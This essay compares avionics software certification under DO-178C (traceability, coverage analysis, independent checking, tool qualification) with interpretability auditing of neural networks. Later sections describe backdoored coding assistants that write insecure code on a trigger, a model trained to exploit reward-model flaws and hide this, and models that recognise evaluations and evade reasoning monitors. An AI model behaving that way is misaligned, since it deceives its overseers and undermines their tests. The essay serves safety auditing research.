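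One objection is that this comparison overstates how much engineers can learn about the intent behind legacy software. Programmers forget why they wrote things, copy code they don't understand and leave for other jobs. Verocel's programmable logic project lost its expert partway through, and the Ada library never had an intended role on a particular aircraft. If authorities approved these projects, they can't have needed a complete record of the original programmers' intentions.

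The usual reply is that reverse engineers could often ask the people who made the software, as Verocel could ask AdaCore. The survey also found that most developers had access to domain experts, but this is weaker support because the question didn't cover whether those experts had written the software. An autopilot expert may know exactly what an autopilot should do without ever having seen the code.

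Another weakness in the reply is that a maker's explanation can help an engineer understand the code but doesn't establish that the behaviour is safe. In the door latch case, the wire would still have overheated even if the programmer had explained the delay honestly and in full.

The objection is therefore largely right about what approval requires. A certifier needs a current statement of what the product should do, from someone authorised to make it, and a judgement on any behaviour the statement doesn't cover. The original programmer's thoughts are useful evidence for both but aren't essential. A network's developer could provide both the statement and the judgement, and for a narrow task like collision avoidance, much of the statement already exists.

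The reply is right about the amount of work. When Verocel's engineers find `&` where they expected `&&`, they can ask the customer and may learn the same day that it was a mistake. Nobody can tell researchers whether a weight is a mistake, so they would have to work out what each unexplained mechanism does and then argue about whether its effects are acceptable. A large language model could contain a great many such mechanisms.

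## Whether every part is accounted for

An expert can judge only the behaviour that someone has written down. If a reconstruction leaves out the door latch's delay loop, the safety assessment will not cover the overheated wire, however good the rest of the description. Aviation authorities therefore expect applicants to account for the whole program, and the main way to check this is traceability.

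### Links in both directions

Following the links down from the requirements reveals missing functions, and following them up from the code reveals functions that nobody asked for.

A reverse engineer is more likely to overlook a missing function, such as the response to the amber status. Programmers often write and test a few cases first, intending to come back for the rest. A careful programmer marks the gap with an empty statement and a comment, but others may leave no sign of it.

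For the Ada library, Verocel recorded links from high-level requirements through low-level requirements to source code, and from requirements through test cases and test procedures to test results. A tool can check that every link exists, but a reviewer has to judge whether each link makes sense. The reviewer should read the code in light of the requirement above it, not the other way round.

Robustness checks, which guard against bad input, often have no requirement to link to. Romanski and colleagues advise writing a low-level requirement for every such check. This also solves a testing problem, because a check without a requirement can't have a test that counts under DO-178C. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that some developers had treated robustness tests as extras on top of the requirement-based ones, and that DO-178C ended this by making every test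 start from a requirement.

### Dead, deactivated and extraneous code

Code can lack a purpose on a particular aircraft for several reasons, and DO-178C treats them differently.

| Kind of code | Can it run in service? | Does it trace to a requirement? | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | No | No | Removes it |
| Extraneous but not dead | Possibly | No | Removes it |
| Deactivated | Not in this configuration | Yes | Keeps it and prevents accidental activation |

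Dead code might be left over from an abandoned design. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23 (2010), an international working group on weaknesses in programming languages, quotes the DO-178B definition of dead code, which covers data as well as code. The group also warns about code that everyone believes is dead but that runs by accident.

DO-178C introduced a broader category called extraneous code. According to Pothon, it includes dead code and any other code that exists because of an error, whether or not it can run. Applicants can leave it in the source files only if they show that it is absent from the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

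Deactivated code is included in a program on purpose. For example, a supplier might sell one program to two airlines, only one of which bought a second altimeter. The code for the second altimeter traces to a requirement, but it should never run on the other airline's aircraft. Under DO-178C, designers should plan for this early and build a mechanism that stops the code from running by accident.

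### What structural coverage measures

Structural coverage can also reveal code that traces to no requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why aviation relies on structural coverage. Nobody had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality, and the statistical methods that work for physical parts don't work for programs. Structural coverage at least gives some indication of how complete the testing was.

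The required measure becomes stricter from Level C to Level A. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the rule about each condition's separate effect that Heimdahl and colleagues questioned.

The horn's decision has two conditions, so MC/DC takes three tests:

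| Test | Below 500 feet? | Gear up? | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 feet, gear up | True | True | On |
| 500 feet, gear up | False | True | Off |
| 499 feet, gear down | True | False | Off |

The horn sounds at 499 feet with the gear up. Climbing to 500 feet changes only the altitude condition, and lowering the gear at 499 feet changes only the gear condition. Either change stops the horn.

Two tests are too few. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", a test at 499 feet with the gear up and another at 600 feet with the gear down would both pass, even though both conditions and the decision had taken both values. The test at 500 feet with the gear up would expose the mistake, because the horn would sound. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead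 of 1,024.

Sometimes a condition appears twice in the same decision:

`horn = (low && gear_up) || (sinking_fast && gear_up);`

A tester can't change `gear_up` in one place and hold it fixed in the other. DO-178C officially allows a variant called masking MC/DC, which Pothon says authorities had already accepted in practice. If the tester keeps `sinking_fast` false, the second half of the line is false regardless of the value of `gear_up`, so any change in the horn must come from the first half.

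When some code has not run by the end of testing, the team has to explain why. The tests may have missed a case, a requirement may be missing, or the code may be dead or deactivated. Only requirement-based tests count towards structural coverage, because a tester who writes a test just to reach an unexecuted line raises the coverage figure without learning why the line exists.

### The branch that silences the warning

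Reverse engineering can defeat this check. Suppose mechanics once tested the landing gear with the aircraft on jacks. The altitude was zero, the wheels went up and the horn blared, so a programmer silenced it in mode 7, which only the test rig used:

```
horn = (altitude_ft < 500) && gear_up;
if (mode == 7)
    horn = false;
```

Nobody removed the branch, and years later another team assigned mode 7 to a type of landing approach.

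If the three tests above were run in any other mode, they would all pass without executing `horn = false`. Coverage analysis would reveal the gap, and somebody would have to explain the line.

Suppose an engineer reconstructing requirements from this code sees the branch and writes, "In mode 7, the software shall keep the horn off." A tester turns this into a fourth test, which expects silence at 499 feet with the gear up in mode 7, and the test passes.

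| Check | Before the new requirement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement-based tests | All pass | All pass |
| Structural coverage | One line never runs | Complete |
| Code traces to a software requirement | No, for the branch | Yes |
| Software requirement traces to a system requirement | Not applicable | No |

The fault now looks like part of the design. Only the last check exposes it, because the system requirement is to warn the crew whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its gear up, and it makes no exception for mode 7.

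Even that check fails if the engineer links the new requirement to the general one about the horn. A tool would accept the link, since both concern the same warning. A reviewer who reads both should notice that they contradict each other. The team could then delete the branch or, if mechanics still need it, get a system requirement for it and make sure it can't run in flight. Recording the new requirement as derived would at least send it to the safety assessment.

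Romanski and colleagues illustrate the trap with debugging code, which programmers add to record what a program is doing and sometimes forget to remove. They warn that once someone has written requirements for this code, it "will no longer appear as dead code". They aren't very worried about this example, because code that only records the program's state doesn't change that state, and comments often identify it as debugging code. The mode 7 branch is more dangerous because it changes what the crew hears.

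The trap may also help explain why coverage analysis found only 4% of the serious problems in Verocel's projects. When engineers write requirements from the code, most of the code gets a requirement and then a test, whether or not the aircraft needs that code. The order of work probably also contributed to the low figure.

### A hidden trigger described as one more function

A neural network can contain something like the mode 7 branch. For example, someone could train a coding assistant with a backdoor, so that it writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain project name and behaves normally otherwise. An interpretability researcher might find a neuron that detects the name, trace its effect on the output, and confirm that suppressing it stops the insecure code. The catalogue entry for that neuron, "detects a project name and changes coding style", would be accurate, but it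 would look much like thousands of other entries.

The researcher cannot tell from the description alone whether the trigger is a fault, and has to check whether the developer's specification permits the behaviour. A trigger that produces insecure code is easy to classify, but one that made the assistant slightly more flattering would be harder.

Comparing two versions of a network can help. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower set of examples, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the models had deliberately planted backdoors. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and the neurons involved had largely kept the functions they had before fine-tuning. Avionics teams similarly concentrate on what changed since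 the last approved baseline. The comparison offers much less protection if the trigger was already in the original model, because nobody has approved that model as a baseline.

Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the ones that generalised best seemed to work through mechanisms resembling backdoors. This is like an avionics developer thinking it has deleted code that it has only deactivated. Deactivated code can be acceptable on an aircraft, but the applicant has to declare it and show what stops it from running, and a developer who believes the knowledge is gone has no reason to do either.

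### Why coverage doesn't carry over to networks

Structural coverage is informative for ordinary programs because each run takes some branches and skips others. In a typical neural network, almost every weight is used in every run. The one-unit horn network multiplies both inputs by their weights and adds the results at any altitude, so a single test executes all of its arithmetic but doesn't show whether the threshold is at 496 feet or 800.

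Some networks have something like branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component sends each piece of text to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the rest stay idle. A tester could record which experts ran, but an expert that never ran would not indicate a missing requirement, because no requirement called for it.

A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero also acts a little like a branch, since it is either on or off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. That is too many to test, although many of them can probably never occur.

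In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that exceed a chosen level of activity in at least one test. It is easy to calculate but often too easy to satisfy. In the horn network, one test at 400 feet with the gear up activates the only neuron and gives full coverage. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage produced better tests for image and driving networks. They found that increasing coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs, and they doubted that higher coverage was a meaningful goal.

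A better formula might help with testing, but researchers would still have no requirements to explain why an inactive neuron is there. An avionics team can use the software's requirements to answer that question about an unexecuted line of code.

### What feature-based explanations leave over

Researchers can instead ask how much of a network's computation their explanations account for. Anthropic (2025) describes first identifying features and then working out the circuits through which they interact.

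A common tool for the first step is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. The reconstruction is never exact. Suppose two neurons have activity 3 and 4, and the features reproduce it as 2.4 and 3.2. The remainder is 0.6 and 0.8. By the usual measure, which squares the numbers, the features explain

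1 − (0.6² + 0.8²) / (3² + 4²) = 0.96,

or 96% of the activity. Yet the remainder is a fifth as large as the original, and nobody knows what it does.

The unexplained part of a model's activity can affect its performance. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the reconstruction from an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

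Anthropic's attribution graphs carry out the second step for one prompt at a time. Researchers build a substitute network that uses features in place of neurons, then calculate how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output. They add whatever the features fail to reproduce to the graph as an error term, so that the totals match the original network. The graph also takes the network's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

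The error terms are good practice because they show how much is missing. They would still fail an avionics audit, because an applicant can't submit requirements for most of the program and leave the rest unexplained.

A high average score is also weak evidence that an explanation is complete. If a hidden trigger affects one input in 100,000, an explanation that omits it can still predict the right behaviour 99.999% of the time. Researchers can therefore get a high score by explaining what the network usually does, without finding rare behaviour like the mode 7 branch.

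### The 2026 case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated ones into the same neurons.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata blames flaws in the early network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change to the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions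 of weights, but describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

Other work suggests the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than those built from autoencoder features. According to Shone and Dunlap's summary, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

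If this is right, it changes the completeness problem considerably. Neurons are the network's own parts, so a list of them has a known length and leaves no reconstruction error. A reviewer could ask for a description of every neuron, much as an avionics reviewer can ask about every function in a program. Researchers using autoencoders have no such list, because they can't tell how many features they have missed.

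The descriptions can still be incomplete. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, but these neurons can have other jobs too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, sorts neurons into those with one mode of operation, those with mostly one and those with several. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A reviewer who had read only "responds to Colorado" would have missed this seemingly harmless mode, and a planted trigger could be just as rare.

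Tigges and colleagues also measured how few neurons a model needs at a time. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, they kept only the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or about 7.8%, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This is an impressive result for understanding what the model mostly does, but the 2.9% is an average, so the discarded 92% could include neurons that matter on rare inputs.

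### Scale and automated interpretation

The thirteen Verocel projects came to about 250,000 lines of code. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model by current standards, has 35 billion weights, or about 139,000 for each of those lines. Nobody proposes to write a requirement for each weight, so a fairer comparison would count neurons, which are closer to lines of code because each has a describable function.

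In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the Qwen measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. Both sides of the argument can cite this result, since larger models use a smaller share of their neurons but an explanation of any one prediction has more parts.

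The largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons each, or about 1.33 million in total. By inneratom-ai's measure, it needs roughly 287,000 of them to process a single token, which is more than the number of lines in all thirteen avionics projects. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 111 working years to describe them all, and the descriptions would not explain how the neurons work together.

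AI agents could remove much of this obstacle. Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions in several ways, including by using them to predict when the neurons would fire. This improves on a catalogue that nobody checks. Agents can work in parallel and don't get bored, and the cost of running them is likely to keep falling.

Neurons are also only part of a language model. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers the layers that contain the neurons fairly tractable already, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects researchers to need different methods for attention and for the stream of activity that carries information between layers. A complete account would have to cover these parts too, as well as the connections between them.

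Even if agents described 99% of Gemma's neurons correctly, about 13,000 descriptions would be wrong. Avionics reviewers also make mistakes, but they have far fewer items to check and can compare each one with the higher-level requirement it should meet.

Automation doesn't yet supply that comparison. An agent that described the mode 7 branch perfectly would write the same requirement that hid the fault. It would also need to ask what the branch was for, and for most neurons the answer to that question would be too vague to use. For example, a neuron for Colorado traces to something like "the model should know about the world", which could justify almost any neuron.

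Searching only for parts that contradict a requirement looks more feasible than finding a requirement for every part. Developers could have agents compare each part's description with the prohibitions in the model's specification, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons, and report possible conflicts to a person. This could catch a trigger for insecure code if the agents had correctly described the trigger and not just the neuron's more common function.

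## Whether the reconstruction has been checked independently

An AI agent's description of a neuron may be wrong, as may a requirement that an engineer wrote from code. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do at least some of the checking.

Checking matters more in reverse engineering because, as Romanski and colleagues point out, the team can't assume that the code it starts from is correct. Reviewers can correctly confirm that a requirement matches the code even when both are wrong.

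### How avionics teams separate the checker from the author

Suppose the horn's code compares a variable called `altitude` with 500, and the sensor reports metres. The horn will sound below 1,640 feet instead of 500. Early testers didn't notice because they only tried very low heights, where the horn sounded every time. Years later, an engineer assumes the number is in feet and writes the requirement as "below 500 feet". A reviewer who reads the code first sees 500 in both places, knows that the software has always worked, and approves the requirement.

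The first safeguard is that someone other than the author verifies the work, although the verifier can work for the same company. Where the standard calls for independence, programmers also can't write the tests for the low-level requirements that their own code implements. In a reconstruction, the programmer may have left long ago, and the assumption about feet comes from the person who wrote the requirements. To serve its purpose, the rule should also prevent that person from writing the tests.

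A second person may still make the same assumption, so the order in which they read the material also matters. A reviewer who starts from "below 500 feet" has to ask how the software gets a height in feet, and can find the answer in the sensor's specification.

Tests written from the requirement can expose the same fault. A tester might simulate an aircraft at 600 feet with its gear up, which makes the sensor report 183. The tester expects silence, but the horn sounds. The test has to go through the real interface, because a test that feeds the numbers 499 and 500 directly into the function will pass.

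If engineers rely on a tool's output without checking it themselves, they must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is fit for its purpose.

Interpretability researchers have a rough equivalent of each safeguard.

| Avionics safeguard | Closest interpretability practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author verifies | Other researchers reanalyse a published result | Nobody has to do this before others rely on the result |
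| Review starts from the requirement | Researchers start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network | They choose the algorithm themselves |
| Tests come from the requirement | Researchers predict behaviour on new inputs, then run them | Internal steps have no requirements |
| Engineers qualify their tools | Researchers try tools on networks with known answers | The field has no agreed pass mark |

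Outside reanalysis does happen and can be valuable. A second group found the missing step in the modular addition networks because it wasn't satisfied with the first group's account.

### Intervention tests on a Lion King question

In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay for Goodfire, the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

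Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, notes that the essay doesn't report how the researchers chose the size of the group or how they removed it. Yavuz ran similar tests on smaller models, with groups of 12 neurons. These tests show how much the results depend on the choice of intervention, but they are not a replication of Goodfire's result.

The question leads from the film to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz measured the model's preference as a margin:

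margin = score("Scar") − score("Simba").

If an intervention moves the margin from 4 to 1, it has removed 75% of the preference. If it removes more than 100%, the model prefers "Simba".

Ablation means switching neurons off, usually by setting their activity to zero or to an average. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting one group of 12 neurons to zero changed the answer to "Simba". This shows that the neurons affect the answer, but not what they do. When Yavuz did the same for a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the model answered "France", which was neither the correct answer, Italy, nor the intermediate step.

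Activation patching replaces activity instead of deleting it. Yavuz recorded the activity of neurons while the model answered "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", then copied it into the same neurons while the model answered the longer question. The answer again became "Simba". In 26 of 32 combinations of model and question, patching made the answer begin with the intermediate step. Patching random neurons never made the model prefer that step.

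Copying in activity from an unrelated question also removed much of the preference for the right answer, typically 85% to 92% depending on the model. Part of the effect is therefore disruption, so the result doesn't establish that the group carries the name "Simba". Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate step.

Causal scrubbing, which the nonprofit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests such a claim more directly, but Yavuz did not use it. Researchers replace a component's activity with activity from another input that should be equivalent if their explanation is right. If these neurons carry only the name of the main character, swapping in activity from any other question that passes through Simba should leave "Scar" unchanged. A drop in performance would mean the neurons also carry something the explanation omits.

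Another of Yavuz's experiments gives a reason not to rely on ablation alone. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two answers to questions about capital cities, and Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had a strong effect when set to zero.

| Intervention | Loss of preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Set 12 random neurons to zero | about 0% |
| Give the 12 neurons their activity from other capital questions | about 0% |

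The group of neurons passed the usual comparison with random neurons, and its effect carried over to new wordings and questions. But its activity hardly varied between questions, so it can't have carried much information about Paris in particular. Similarly, cutting the power to the landing gear horn would silence it at every altitude, but this wouldn't show that the power cable carries the altitude reading.

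Yavuz also tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where a whole group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. These counts rely on the margin, and Yavuz did not check the separate subsets by having the model write out an answer. Still, "these 12 neurons produce the answer" would be a poor low-level requirement if four of them, or a different four, were enough to produce it.

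The procedure had some of the discipline of an avionics project. Yavuz chose each group using one wording of the question, fixed the group before trying other wordings, wrote down the decision rules in advance and listed every later change.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may pass the same strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

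Their main example was a network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An aircraft could use this for a light that comes on when two landing gear sensors disagree. One engineer might describe the rule as "either sensor reports up, but not both", and another as "sensor A reports up and sensor B reports down, or the other way round". The light behaves the same under both descriptions, but the intermediate steps differ.

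Ordinary source code shows which steps the programmer used. The steps are harder to see in a neural network. A hypothetical example is a neuron whose activity is the number of sensors reporting "up".

| Sensor A | Sensor B | Neuron's activity | Above 0.5? | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | 0 | No | No |
| Up | Down | 1 | Yes | No |
| Down | Up | 1 | Yes | No |
| Up | Up | 2 | Yes | Yes |

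The neuron computes "either is up" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "both are up" with a cut-off of 1.5. Nothing in the neuron is a reason to choose one cut-off over the other.

The real network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed the rule perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in an average of about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

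None of the many other networks they trained on simple logical rules had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the search that started from algorithms. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, at least up to four rules.

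One reply is that toy networks have little in common with language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but want someone to demonstrate that it does. Yavuz found both overlapping and separate subsets, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear entirely, although that study compared groups of neurons, not complete algorithms.

A second, pragmatic reply is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody considers aircraft unsafe because of it.

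Others would tighten the criteria. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient. Causal abstraction also gives a pass-or-fail result, which makes it awkward for judging partial explanations, the only kind available for large models.

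The pragmatic reply seems mostly right for approval. A certifier has no reason to care which description of the disagreement light is true if both give the right answer for every input, and with two sensors there are only four cases to check. In a large network, people want an explanation because they can't check every case, and two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next one. A reviewer should therefore ask for the rival explanations, find inputs where their predictions differ, and test the network on them. Compact proofs avoid the problem by guaranteeing accuracy whichever explanation is correct, but so far only for tiny networks.

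### An audit with a known answer

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then tested whether four teams of auditors could find it.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their flaws. The researchers wrote documents describing invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on them. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide this. The model also exploited other flaws it had seen only in the documents.

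The teams didn't know what the objective was. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed.

This is encouraging evidence that independent people with enough access can find something a model's makers have hidden. It doesn't show that interpretability was essential, because the successful teams also had the training data, where the invented flaws appeared in plain language. They also knew there was something to find. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know that, and if they find no hidden objectives, they can't tell whether there are none or they missed them.

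Later in 2025, Anthropic repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors. A single agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea in AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their auditing agent did best with tools that questioned the model using varied prompts, without looking inside it. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the agent.

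AuditBench also suggests that the original audit was fairly easy. Hidden behaviour was easier to detect in models that had learned it from invented documents than in models trained on examples of it, and the 2025 model had learned partly from such documents.

### Qualifying an interpretability tool

Avionics engineers would recognise these audits as a way to test a tool by planting faults for it to find. The standard for such tests is DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. Reverse engineering is usually done when an applicant upgrades an old development baseline. According to the FAA circular, the applicant must then also update its tool qualification processes. It can't claim that its unmodified older tools meet DO-330 just because the software now meets DO-178C.

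DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, based on the harm a faulty tool could do. For Level A software, a tool that generates flight code needs the strictest level, TQL-1, if nobody checks its output. A tool that only looks for errors can't introduce them into the aircraft's software, so it usually needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the applicant also uses its results to justify skipping another check.

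Even at TQL-5, the applicant must write down what the tool has to do and show that it does it in the setting where the team will use it. For a tool that searches networks for hidden triggers, a testable requirement might be "In networks of this design, with up to 10 billion weights, report every neuron whose removal stops a planted trigger from working." A requirement like "helps researchers understand models" would be useless because it can't be tested.

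The developers would then need networks whose correct explanations are known before the test begins. They could plant triggers, as in the audits. They could also use Tracr, a program that DeepMind researchers released in 2023 to convert readable code into the weights of a transformer.

If the tool finds all 100 planted triggers, the test supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that it misses no more than about 3% of triggers. This is because a tool with a true miss rate of p would find all 100 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. That bound is far higher than the failure rates in the aviation tables. It also applies only to triggers like the planted ones, and someone who wants to hide a trigger will look for a different kind.

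The tests must also include networks that have learned nothing, because interpretability tools have produced convincing results from such networks before. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Some methods produced much the same picture after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as features from trained models.

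Interventions can also mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that patching may activate a dormant pathway, a route through the network that plays no part in its normal behaviour. An explanation based on the patch would then describe something the network can do but normally doesn't. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the method they were defending still lets people predict and control the network. Both sides may be right, but to qualify the tool they would have to state whether it is for steering a model or for explaining how the model works when nobody is steering it.

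Yavuz repeated measurements while changing how many inputs the computer processed at once, and one model's scores moved by up to half a point. Yavuz therefore ignored interactions smaller than three times this noise. A qualified tool would need a similar stated threshold.

### When the model recognises the test

Requirement-based testing assumes that software behaves the same way in tests as in service, but even ordinary programs can violate this assumption. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. A programmer has to write such a function, and a reviewer with the source code can look for it, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

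Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, from November 2026, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes good test results weaker evidence of good behavior, since a model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same results as one that always behaves well. These findings don't prove that the model behaves worse when it thinks no one is testing it.

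Training can create a related problem even if a model never recognises a test. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether the models simply learned in training to do well on them.

Interpretability offers a partial remedy that behavioural testing lacks. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with recognising tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This kind of check doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself, but it does require finding all the relevant activity. The suppression might also cause some misbehaviour by itself, just as switching off neurons turned Italy into France, so researchers would need to compare it with suppressing unrelated activity of similar strength.

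### Designated representatives and embedded assessors

Someone also has to judge whether the checking is good enough, and in aviation that is often a designated engineering representative, as it was for most of Verocel's projects. The applicant pays these representatives, whether they are employees or outside consultants, but the FAA appoints them, defines what they may approve and can withdraw the appointment. The FAA can also ask for any of the life cycle data.

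AI companies began bringing in outside assessors in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who get company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

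OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, an interpretability company, now serves as an outside checker.

| | Designated engineering representative | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The FAA appoints them; the applicant employs or hires them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
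| What they can see | The certification data they are to approve | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Material within an agreed scope |
| What they produce | An approval on the FAA's behalf | Published assessments, subject to redaction | Published assessments, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
| Whether they can refuse approval | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The physical setup is similar, but a bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers over the bank. A month before the terms appeared, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that an accountant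 with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out assessors who own shares in the company. Aviation is also a poor model of independence, because a checker appointed by a regulator still faces pressure from their employer. A congressional investigation of the 737 MAX criticised Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA but had not told the agency about problems they knew of.

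In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could not veto publication of that disagreement.

Anthropic could remove evidence, but Сизов says the permitted redactions fell into narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one without seeing it.

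Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms at the time allowed the company to redact anything or block publication. That review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Deeper access gives assessors better evidence, but more of it is likely to be secret. A designated representative also sees confidential data, and the public accepts this because the representative judges the data against written objectives and signs with legal force.

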